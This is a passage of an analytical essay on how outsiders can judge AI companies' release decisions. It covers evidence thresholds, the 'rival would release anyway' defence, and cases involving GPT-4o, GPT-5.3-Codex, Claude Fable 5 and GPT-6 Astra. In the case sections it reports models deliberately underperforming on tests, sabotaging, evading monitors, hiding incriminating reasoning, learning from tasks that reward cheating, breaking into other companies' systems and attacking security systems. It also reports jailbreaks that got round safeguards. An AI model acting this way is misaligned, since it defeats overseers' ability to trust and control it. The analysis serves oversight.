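Small errors in the ratios also compound. If all three are too high by half, the correct answer is 40% instead of 69%, and if all three are too low by a third, it is 88%. A critic who reports "69%" is therefore claiming far more precision than she has, and "probably, but not by much" would be more honest.

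She must also count evidence in the company's favour, which people who suspect a company can easily forget because they look for bad news. Suppose an outside tester examined the model before launch and found nothing dangerous, and that this result is half as likely for a grossly careless release as for any other. The ratio is then 0.5, which lowers her probability that the release was grossly careless from 69% to 53%.

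When the numbers are this uncertain, the calculation is most useful for finding out what people disagree about. Two people who reach 30% and 80% from the same articles can compare their inputs. They may find that they disagree only about whether the testers' complaints were independent, which a journalist might be able to settle with a phone call.

### How much proof each response needs

A California jury decides a negligence claim by asking whether it is more likely to be true than not. American courts require "clear and convincing" evidence for some more serious civil claims, and proof beyond reasonable doubt for criminal convictions. Judges seldom attach percentages to these two higher standards, but the principle is that more serious consequences require stronger proof.

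An outsider can apply the same principle by comparing two mistakes. Let F be the harm done by acting against a company that doesn't deserve it, and M the harm done by failing to act against one that does. If the charge is true with probability p, acting is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means that

p > F/(F + M)

Asking a question does little harm to an innocent company. If wrongly asking is one ninth as bad as wrongly staying quiet, the critic should ask whenever the charge has more than a 10% chance of being true. Public criticism can damage a reputation, so she might treat the two mistakes as equally bad and wait for 50%. A regulator considering a heavy fine might think that punishing an innocent company is three times as bad as letting a guilty one go, and would then need 75%. (The old maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one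 innocent person to suffer implies about 91%.)

| Response | Probability needed | Gross carelessness, separate sources (69%) | Gross carelessness, one leak (43%) | Recklessness, separate sources (41%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions | 10% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public criticism | 50% | Yes | No | No |
| Sanction | 75% | No | No | No |

Reasonable people will set these thresholds differently because they depend on value judgements. Someone who thinks a false accusation is twice as bad as a missed one would need to be 67% confident that the accusation is true before criticising the company in public. The invented case only just reaches that level.

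A regulator should also need evidence about the company itself before imposing a sanction. With a starting probability of 30%, the same three stories raise the probability to 79%, which passes the regulator's threshold. But the extra ten points come entirely from what other companies have done. It would be unfair to fine a developer because its competitors are often careless, and a regulator that can demand documents doesn't need to rely on such averages.

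A critic can often avoid the problem by making a narrower accusation. In the invented case, she may be able to confirm with customers that they received no system card. If so, she can criticise the company for that straight away and ask questions about the rest.

### Writing a conditional verdict

Critics often have to publish before they know the most important fact. Transformer, an AI newsletter, called the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory" before Google had published a model card for it. The newsletter was right that the card was missing and that Google had promised one. But whether such a harsh verdict was justified depended on whether Google had finished testing, which nobody outside the company could know.

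A conditional verdict states the missing fact openly and gives a conclusion for each possibility. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it might read:

Google should have published its safety results before it offered Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public. If it had finished testing for severe dangers by 25 March 2025 and had the results it reported in April, its failure was not publishing them sooner, and there is no good public evidence that the release was dangerous. If those tests were unfinished, the release was probably negligent, even though the results turned out to be reassuring. Google's statements make the first possibility more likely. Nothing public shows that its leaders ignored a specific warning, so a charge of recklessness is not justified.

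The opening sentence holds whichever possibility is true, so Google can't rebut it by pointing to the uncertainty. The rest depends on a date that Google knows and could publish without helping an attacker. The parliamentarians made a similar point in their letter when they asked Google for exact testing timelines for future releases.

For the invented company, the verdict would depend on the sources:

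The company was probably grossly careless if the three reports come from different people. If they come from one person, the case is worth investigating but not yet strong enough for an accusation. There isn't enough evidence to call the release reckless, though a written warning to whoever approved it could change that.

A critic can also use conditions to avoid saying anything. "If the company ignored the danger, it was reckless" is true of every company, so readers learn nothing about this one from it. A useful condition is a fact that somebody could check, and the critic should say which way she thinks it will turn out. She should also put the question to the company and give it a reasonable time to reply, perhaps two weeks. If the company doesn't answer and has no good reason to withhold the answer, she can count its silence as further evidence and revise her verdict.

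## Testing the defence that a rival would have released anyway

When critics ask why a company released a risky model, it may answer that holding back would have achieved nothing, because a competitor was about to release something just as dangerous. Because this answer compares the company's own risk with a rival's, it makes it hard for the company to deny that it knew about the risk. A charge of recklessness then depends mainly on whether the risk was justified, which outsiders can examine more easily than what the company knew.

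### The argument and its strongest form

In the company's own voice, the defence runs as follows:

1. A rival will soon release a comparable model.
2. The rival's release will be at least as dangerous as ours.
3. Our release therefore adds little risk, or even lowers it.
4. So our release is justified.

Step 3 is a claim about marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what would have existed without it. Step 4 doesn't automatically follow from it. A shopkeeper can't justify selling fireworks to a ten-year-old by pointing out that the shop next door would have sold them, and courts don't accept common industry practice as a complete excuse. But if a release lowers the total danger, the company is closer to a surgeon whose risky operation is the patient's best chance.

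A broader version of the defence extends beyond a single release. It holds that a careful company must stay at the front, because only leading developers can do the most useful safety research and influence the rules. Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators.

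### What the numbers require

Suppose a company's release would carry a 2% risk of catastrophe. A rival has an 80% chance of releasing its own model, which would carry a 3% risk. If the company holds back, the risk is 0.8 × 3%, or 2.4%. If the company releases and the rival drops out, the risk is 2%. But if the company releases and the rival is still 80% likely to do so, the combined risk is about 4.4%.

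In general, releasing lowers the total only if

company's risk < share of rival's risk removed × chance rival releases × rival's risk

Here the defence succeeds only if the release removes more than 2/2.4, or five sixths, of the rival's risk.

| What the company does | What the rival does | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Acts as planned | 2.4% |
| Releases | Drops out | 2.0% |
| Releases | Poses half as much risk as planned | 3.2% |
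| Releases | Acts as planned | 4.4% |
| Releases | Hurries, which raises its model's risk to 3.5% | 4.8% |
| Holds back | Takes more care, which cuts its model's risk to 2.5% | 2.0% |

The company also has to be fairly sure the rival will release. If the chance is only 60%, holding back leaves a risk of 1.8%, and releasing makes things worse even if the rival then drops out. Competitors may overestimate this chance, as the structural biologists did when they imagined losing races to publish.

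Step 2 is too weak as it stands. If the rival's model is only as dangerous as the company's, at 2%, holding back would leave a risk of 1.6%. Releasing can lower the total risk only if the rival's model carries a risk above 2.5%. The company must also judge its rival from outside, with much the same evidence as any other critic, and if two companies each believe the other is more careless, at least one of them is wrong.

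How soon the rival would have released also matters. If the 2% risk covers a year of use and the rival launches six months later, about half of that risk falls in months when nobody would otherwise have had such a model. People who defend against its misuse also have six months less to prepare.

Adding the two risks can overstate how much risk the company's release adds, because the same disaster might happen with either model. A terrorist who could get help from the rival's model gains little from a second one. Suppose that everyone who could cause a catastrophe with the company's model could also do it with the rival's. If the company releases, the total risk is then 3% if the rival also releases and 2% if it doesn't. Weighted by the rival's chance of releasing, the average is 2.8%. That is far below the 4.4% from adding the risks, but still more than the 2.4% from holding back.

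The defence is much stronger if the rival has already released its model than if the company claims only that the rival would have, and an outsider should treat the two cases differently. With complete overlap, once the rival has released its model, the world faces a 3% risk whatever the company does, so a second model adds no risk.

### How a release changes what rivals do

A release may add no harm if its risks overlap with those of a rival's model, but it lowers the total risk only if it makes the rival's model less dangerous or less widely used. How it could do so depends on the type of harm. If a model sometimes gives bad medical advice, the harm grows with the number of users, so every customer the safer company wins from the rival reduces it. To remove five sixths of the rival's risk in this way, the company would have to win five sixths of the rival's customers.

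Winning customers does much less to prevent deliberate misuse. Someone who wants to make a weapon will look for the model with the weakest safeguards, and will find it even if it has only a tenth of the market.

The company's release could also help people prepare for the rival's. Anthropic's decision to give Mythos Preview to software defenders first may have reduced the damage that a rival's hacking model could later do. But this example supports a limited release to defenders more than a general one.

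Axios reports that American companies and policymakers fear that a unilateral slowdown would cede the frontier to China, where models with published weights are closing the gap. An American company can plausibly say that its own caution won't stop those models, which strengthens part of the defence. Another part is weaker, because the company's releases won't stop them either.

Releasing may also make the rival hurry. If the Raine family's allegation is true, OpenAI brought forward the launch of GPT-4o because Google was about to make an announcement. A company that releases first may therefore cause part of the danger it uses as an excuse. If two companies each release because they expect the other to, they make each other's predictions come true, and both can then say they were right.

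Holding back can have the opposite effect, although in Gan's model one company's restraint slows its rivals only partly. In the example, if the company's caution leads the rival to cut its model's risk even slightly, from 3% to 2.5%, holding back leaves a total risk of 2%. Releasing could not then bring the total any lower, even if it drove the rival out of the market.

An outsider who is told that a rival would have released anyway should ask what the rival had planned before the company announced its own launch. A rival's release the following week proves little, because the company's launch may have prompted it.

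### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI wrote a narrow version of the argument into its safety framework in April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers dangers that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In a section on marginal risk, the company considers what to do if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then lower the safeguards it requires of itself, after rigorously confirming that this has happened, but only if it:

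- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), put it more loosely: "we may adjust our requirements". Critics concentrated on that line. In Goldman and Kahn's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025), Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, concluded that competitive pressure, not safety, governs OpenAI's decisions. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said that the race to the bottom was speeding up. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology worried more generally about companies changing their standards just as their models approach a danger.

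The clause is better than these reactions suggest. It applies only after a rival has acted, which is when the defence is strongest, and OpenAI can't use it in secret without breaking its own rules. Goldman and Kahn write that OpenAI would consider releasing a model that posed a "critical risk" if a rival had released a similar one, but OpenAI would still have to meet all three conditions.

In the example, the company's model carries a 2% risk and the rival's 3%, so the company could truthfully say it was more protective than the rival. Its release could still raise the total risk from 2.4% to 4.4%. Being safer than the worst developer therefore doesn't make a release safe, and using that as the test lets that developer set the standard. If several companies adopted this test, each could keep weakening its safeguards as long as they stayed slightly stronger than the worst developer's.

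The defence then depends entirely on the first condition. OpenAI judges for itself whether that condition is met, and it doesn't define "meaningfully". Even a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the probability of a harm that would kill 5,000 people means five more expected deaths. Ten releases that each add 0.1 points together add a full point, though each company can call its own contribution small.

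Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions in a less visible way. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal team that recommends whether safeguards are sufficient, routinely considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. The three conditions apply to lowering OpenAI's requirements, not to this routine judgement. A rival's carelessness could therefore help an OpenAI model pass without OpenAI announcing a change to its rules.

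### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's February 2026 revision relies on the broader argument about staying at the front. Its previous policy made an exception for rivals, so the company is not quite accurate when it says that policy promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable "without regard to" whether others did the same. Williams and Freund trace how the exception grew. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second, it could do so if another developer was on track to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

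In its announcement, Anthropic also gave reasons that have less to do with rivals:

- Tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, while laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished.
- Politicians had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and the federal government had done little about safety.
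- One company might be unable to provide the strongest protections alone. RAND, a research institute, calls its highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

These reasons explain why Anthropic might fail to meet its old standard, but not why it would carry on after failing, since a company that can't protect a model can still decline to build it. Only the argument about rivals explains that. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer paused while careless ones moved ahead, had "not yet arisen", so the revision doesn't show that any release up to then depended on the defence.

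The influence Anthropic wants to keep is hard to measure, but it has to be large. In the example, a release that leaves the rival's plans unchanged adds 2 percentage points of risk. If the industry would otherwise run a 20% risk over the next decade, the influence gained from the release would have to cut that risk by a tenth to offset the increase.

Anthropic has some evidence that it influences others, since other developers and several governments adopted its idea of a safety framework. But by its own account, it failed to persuade governments and other companies to act together when models approached its thresholds.

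This record supports having a careful company among the leaders more than it supports any particular launch. The fair comparison for a launch is the same release a few weeks later or with stricter safeguards, and a company that chose either would usually keep its influence. That influence can also lower standards at other companies. Williams and Freund fear that others will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

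They also see an advantage in the change. If Anthropic had left in place both its promise to pause and the exception for rivals, it would have had an incentive to claim that a model added little risk even when it added a lot. They think an open change is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep.

The incentive remains, however, because Anthropic can still justify a release by its marginal risk. When the industry's overall risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on this reasoning, it must explain how it compares with its competitors, what benefits it expects and what it has done to promote regulation. If the reasoning plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, must also approve the report. These checks are useful, but they start with Anthropic's own judgement that the overall risk is high.

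### What a company owes if it believes the defence

A company that sincerely thinks its rivals leave it no choice should be willing to show why. It could name the rival, or describe it to a regulator if the information is confidential. It should also publish its estimate of its own model's risk and explain how the release would reduce the risk from the rival's model. Anthropic promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies. This matters because a company can be no worse than its rivals and still be part of a very dangerous industry.

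A company that uses this defence should also support rules that would make it unnecessary. If competition forces every company to take risks they all regret, a binding rule would protect the careful ones from being undercut. Williams and Freund wrote in early 2026 that Anthropic's efforts to get stronger regulation seemed to fall short of what its own reasoning implied. In June, Amodei called for "more serious and binding regulation", modelled on agencies like the FAA, with technical testing for frontier models. An outsider can check such statements against the bills a company supports and the amendments it asks for.

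The best test of a company's sincerity is whether it will make a conditional promise. It could promise to delay models above a certain level of danger if named rivals did the same and an auditor confirmed it. If the company is right that its rivals won't agree, the promise would barely restrict it. A company that blames its rivals but refuses to make such a promise probably has other reasons for releasing.

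Anthropic has made promises of this kind about its rivals. Two of them cover "highly capable" models, which it currently defines as models that could fit two years of AI progress into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It clearly leads, and nobody else will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
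| There is strong evidence that every relevant rival can contain the risk | To delay until its own protections are at least as good |
| A rival has a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close rival is careless, or hides what it does | No promise to delay |

The last row follows from the others, and it probably describes a race more accurately than the first two. A single secretive competitor is enough to free Anthropic from both promises to delay, because Anthropic can then no longer have the evidence those promises require. Companies that publish more about their safeguards therefore make it harder for other companies to use them as an excuse. In July 2026, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still had an appendix of commitments about competitors.

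### The call to pace the frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The statement had 1,224 signatories by the following day. They warn that AI may soon automate AI research and that its abilities could then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They write that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that ...", and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development.

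The signatories include Amodei, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety at Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that about 10% of Anthropic's employees signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. On the first day, 267 of the 1,134 people then on the list were anonymous, according to a copy of it that akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier*.

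The statement doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause, with a third party to support it, rather than a pause itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Their companies went further on 12 September, when the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace even if it meant less growth (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

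The statement is good evidence that people inside these companies feel the pressure the defence describes, but much weaker evidence that the defence holds for any particular release. A company that can't slow the whole frontier alone can still delay one model, and OpenAI paused its own training after the Hugging Face break-in without an international agreement.

Some critics think the statement is too mild. Mowshowitz quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about AI. Soares compares the situation to a bridge whose engineers disagree about whether its chance of collapsing is 2–20% or 90%. He argues that the authorities would close such a bridge at once, and that its engineers would look bad if they began a joint statement by praising the better commutes it could bring.

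The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google, who signed the statement, thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He still prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, another signatory, would like the companies to design the pacing mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. But an agreement between competitors to slow down could break competition law, as Geoff Penington of OpenAI pointed out when he signed.

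The sharpest criticism of pacing is that it would protect the companies already in the lead. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly preserve those companies' profits. In *Taxi Driver*, the newsletter writer mtslive compares the danger to what happened with New York's taxis, where the industry captured its regulator so thoroughly that permits became almost hereditary. Rules for frontier AI could likewise become so strict that only established companies could bring models to market.

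The companies' interest in such rules is a reason to read their proposals closely, but it doesn't show that pacing is wrong, since a rule can make the public safer and a company richer. The effect on competition depends largely on what the rule restricts. An approval process that costs $50 million takes 0.1% of a year's revenue from a company that earns $50 billion, but a full year's revenue from one that earns $50 million. A limit on how far the most advanced models can go has nearly the opposite effect, because it holds back the leaders and lets others catch up. In the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh analyse, the trailing firm develops at top speed while the leader eventually waits for its rival or for safety to catch up.

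A company that supports only an expensive approval process may be protecting its position. Its claim that competition forces it to hurry is easier to believe if it also accepts a limit that would let rivals catch up.

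## Four release decisions judged on the public record

OpenAI made two of these four decisions, Anthropic made one, and the last involves both companies. GPT-4o comes first because it is the oldest. Insiders, lawyers and state officials have had more than two years to add to what outsiders knew at its launch, so the case helps test how well outside judgement works.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o, May 2024

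OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. The timing makes competitive pressure easy to suspect but doesn't prove it. OpenAI didn't publish a system card with the launch. Jan Leike resigned that week, but his complaint wasn't specific to GPT-4o.

In July, three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that safety staff had felt pressured to rush their tests for catastrophic dangers to meet the launch date. A member of the team responsible said the team had finished the tests in one week, but that this was not a good way to work. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

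On that evidence, a critic could fairly have called the launch hurried and asked OpenAI when each test had ended, but she had no good reason to call the model dangerous. In August, OpenAI published a system card in which it rated the model's abilities in hacking and biological weapons as low.

The lawsuits that followed are about a different kind of harm, and another week of weapons tests would probably have done nothing to protect a vulnerable teenager. The Raine family sued a year after the newspaper story, so their claim that Sam Altman cut the tests to a week may repeat that story rather than add new evidence.

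Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) summarises the state's case as alleging that OpenAI launched ChatGPT deceptively and disregarded safety warnings. The allegation is not itself evidence of awareness. In the complaint, the Florida Attorney General claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and alleges everything else "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things they expect to prove but haven't yet proved.

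The attorneys general of California and Delaware had more leverage, because they were reviewing OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company. According to MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025), they wrote to its board that "the recent deaths are unacceptable". They were judging outcomes, which can't show what OpenAI tested sixteen months earlier.

| Claim about GPT-4o | Standing |
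|---|---|
| OpenAI launched it a day before Google's conference | Established |
| The system card came out almost three months later | Established |
| Tests for catastrophic dangers took about a week | Reported by insiders, one of whom said it was enough |
| Altman overruled staff who wanted more time | Alleged in court, and OpenAI says its testing was thorough |
| Somebody warned him about harm to vulnerable users | Needed for a charge of recklessness, and not established |

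OpenAI very probably rushed its tests for catastrophic dangers. The chance that it was negligent towards vulnerable users is about even, because outsiders don't know how it tested long conversations with people in distress. Recklessness is unproved. A dated message warning Altman about harm to these users would change the verdict, but a message asking for more time on weapons tests would not. Plaintiffs can demand internal documents, so the lawsuits may eventually uncover either kind of message.

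The early verdict that the launch was hurried has held up. But the dispute in 2024 was about catastrophic dangers, because OpenAI had promised to test for those, and the harm it was later sued over got much less attention. There was a clue in the August system card, where OpenAI noted that some early testers had spoken to the model as if they had formed a bond with it.

### OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026

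OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software, on 5 February 2026. Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* that the company believed it had finally pulled ahead in AI coding, one of the industry's most closely watched races. Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework and therefore violating SB 53, the California law that had made such frameworks binding a month earlier.

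A critic can test this charge by comparing two documents that OpenAI published, without knowing what anybody at the company thought. The first is the framework, which requires, among other things, strong safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" once a model reaches "High" ability in hacking. Misalignment here means the model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. The worry is that a model with strong hacking skills, working inside the company, could get around the systems meant to monitor it. The second document is OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

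| Question | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|
| Did the model count as High? | OpenAI treated it as High, because it passed the thresholds on all three hacking benchmarks |
| Were staff using it? | Yes, and a "large-scale" system monitored their use |
| Were the safeguards good enough? | OpenAI wrote that its monitoring reviewed activity only afterwards, and was not adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards |

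Read literally, the rule applied and OpenAI had not met it.

OpenAI rejects this reading. It said in the card that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model combined strong hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*) that the model had completed the full testing process and had not shown such autonomy. OpenAI based that conclusion on indirect tests, and its internal experts agreed. The company said it was "confident" that it had complied with SB 53.

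The framework gives this reply some support, since OpenAI describes the danger there as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. But that phrase is in the risk column, and the safeguards column has no such condition. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that if OpenAI thought the rule was unclear, the company should have clarified it before the release.

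Even on OpenAI's own reading, the model had to lack long-range autonomy, and the company admitted in the card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for this. But the card also says that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and that American government testers saw the model still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model had High hacking ability, so it assumed that it did, which triggered safeguards the company had ready. Yet it assumed that the model had too little autonomy to matter, although it couldn't measure this properly, and so avoided having to apply some safeguards that it didn't have ready.

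OpenAI's best justification is that it saw little sign of danger. Its monitoring suggested that the model rarely misbehaved, and Apollo Research, an outside tester, found low rates of deception. But Apollo also found that the model was better at sabotage than human experts when told to attempt it, and that it sometimes deliberately underperformed on tests. Apollo warned that these abilities weaken any argument that a model is safe because it can't do harm.

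The Midas Project objected to the launch, but this line of the framework covers use by OpenAI's own staff. Any breach therefore happened inside the company, and might have happened even if OpenAI had never released the model. For public release, the framework requires safeguards against misuse. In about ten hours, the UK AI Security Institute found a way around OpenAI's safeguards that worked on 78% of a set of forbidden hacking requests, given up to 200 tries at each. OpenAI answered that no single layer of protection has to be perfect, because it also tracks and bans accounts that misuse the model.

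California's Attorney General declined to confirm or deny an investigation, and no public ruling seems to have followed. Without one, the fairest judgment is that OpenAI probably broke its framework as written, with a likelihood of perhaps two in three. That likelihood is high enough to justify public criticism, but a regulator should look at the company's records before imposing a fine. A breach wouldn't by itself make the release reckless, because a company can misread its own rule in good faith.

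A record from before the model existed would be the most useful. OpenAI's explanation would be convincing if staff had already written in 2025 that the rule applied only to autonomous models. If nobody suggested that reading until the model had passed the hacking thresholds, the company changed the rule when it became inconvenient.

### Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, June 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release. Two months later, it released a more capable model to the public. Critics could easily accuse the company of negligence, arguing that the only important change was that it had become less willing to wait.

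Anthropic replies that the product had changed. It says Fable 5's extra safeguards block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and that only trusted partners got Mythos 5, the version without them. Defenders also had two months to use Mythos Preview to find and repair weaknesses before the public got anything comparable. The safeguards sometimes refuse harmless requests, which can drive customers away.

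The case for release therefore depends almost entirely on the safeguards. Suppose a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests. Someone who makes 100 attempts, each with an independent 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Against a determined attacker, the filter's success rate matters less than whether Anthropic notices and bans people who keep trying.

Anthropic was under pressure to release Fable 5. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company had reportedly filed for a stock market listing at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, days before it published a 4 June report on the dangers of self-improving AI. In the Fudan account, Anthropic called on the leading laboratories to slow down or pause. Tom's Hardware describes a more modest request to keep that option open. The modest version is easier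 to reconcile with launching Fable 5 five days later, since a company can want a general agreement to slow down without slowing down alone. Neither account shows whether the listing influenced the launch date.

In April, Anthropic had rated the overall alignment risk from Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models, and wrote that it would need to speed up its work on protections to keep risks low. The quality of its work that spring is therefore especially relevant, and Anthropic has since published an unusual amount about it. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. Some tasks rewarded the model for cheating, and some training runs accidentally graded the model's private reasoning, which can teach a model to hide its thinking. Anthropic froze changes to these tasks for about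 a month in April and found problems in more than 10% of them. Anthropic also admits that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated checks.

This is evidence that Anthropic rushed, but also that it was willing to lose a month to repair the damage. Anthropic doesn't say in that account how much of Mythos 5's training used the faulty tasks, which is what a critic of the June release most needs to know.

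A second disclosure bears more directly on the safeguards. Anthropic has filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they failed to run on conversations with contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security writer's commentary, adds that the company hadn't noticed the gap earlier. The gap shows that Anthropic could believe for eleven months that a filter was running when it wasn't. It had closed before Fable 5 came out, so it doesn't show that Fable 5's own filters were off.

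The incidents Anthropic disclosed in July are weaker evidence against Fable 5 than they look, because the models involved lacked the public version's safeguards.

A critic can't simply check this release against a published rule, as one can with GPT-5.3-Codex. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) points out that Anthropic's August report leaves hacking out of its main categories of danger. He understands the argument that hacking alone may not be catastrophic enough to qualify, but finds the omission odd. Because of the omission, outsiders have no overall rating to check for hacking, the danger for which Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. OpenAI is easier to accuse partly because it promised more in this area.

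On the public evidence, the release was probably not negligent, and there is no good case for calling it reckless. Anthropic staged the release, added a safeguard aimed at the danger it had identified, and accepted some loss of convenience for the sake of caution. This verdict deserves only moderate confidence, since most of the evidence is Anthropic's own. It would change if testers had found before 9 June that they could easily get round Fable 5's filters, or if nobody had checked that the filters were running everywhere the public could use the model.

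### OpenAI's pause over Astra and Anthropic's reply, August 2026

The last decision began as a choice about training. OpenAI was already tightening its research security after its agents broke into other companies' systems in July. Then a new model, Astra, did unexpectedly well in hacking tests.

| Date in 2026 | Company | What it announced or did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI | Cannot rule out that Astra has "Critical" hacking ability, and pauses work on it that falls short of new security rules |
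| 14 August | Anthropic | Raises its estimate of misalignment risk from very low to low, but sees no need for a pause if its safeguards are followed |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Discloses a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI | Restarts that run |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Discloses that it had also paused some training and testing |
| 1 September | OpenAI | Rates Astra as Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release |
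| 3 September | OpenAI | Releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI did pause training, but only in part. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the models it was preparing for release. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. OpenAI says the new security measures brought "great cost and delays", and estimates that its new monitoring needs about 20% extra computing power for the work being monitored.

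OpenAI's framework again supplies a standard. The company had promised to "halt further development" of a model with Critical hacking ability until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as what the framework required. But according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused only the activities that didn't yet meet its stricter security controls, and some work on Astra continued.

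That isn't necessarily a breach. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet rated Astra as Critical, or that it had already written the new standard, which would end the duty to halt. The first reply is awkward, because in February OpenAI had treated a model as High on the ground that it couldn't rule that rating out. The second depends on when OpenAI finished writing its Critical standard, and it could publish that date without helping hackers.

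Whether Astra was ready for general release on 3 September, 27 days after OpenAI's first warning, is a separate question. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set meant to trick it into forbidden hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modelled on the July break-in and run without the usual cyber safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of trials, and Astra in none. OpenAI also initially limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

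OpenAI reports that in a simulation of 54,000 tasks, its monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. But according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is also less likely than Sol to write incriminating things in its reasoning, and can sometimes evade the monitors when testers ask it to. The lower flag rate could therefore reflect missed misbehaviour. If monitors catch 80 of every 100 bad actions by one model and 40 of every 100 by another, the second will get half as many flags while behaving just as badly. The break-in test is more convincing because it measured what the models did.

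The release looks defensible, but only narrowly, and the public doesn't have enough evidence to support a charge of negligence. The most useful additional evidence would be the prelaunch test results in which Astra escaped the monitors, along with whatever OpenAI's leaders wrote about them. If staff had argued that the monitoring was too weak to rely on and got no answer, the case for negligence would be much stronger.

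Anthropic at first took the opposite position. It argued, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. The company pointed to the safeguards in its 186-page August report. It also had an unreleased model, which the report calls Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plans to release it but was using it heavily inside the company.

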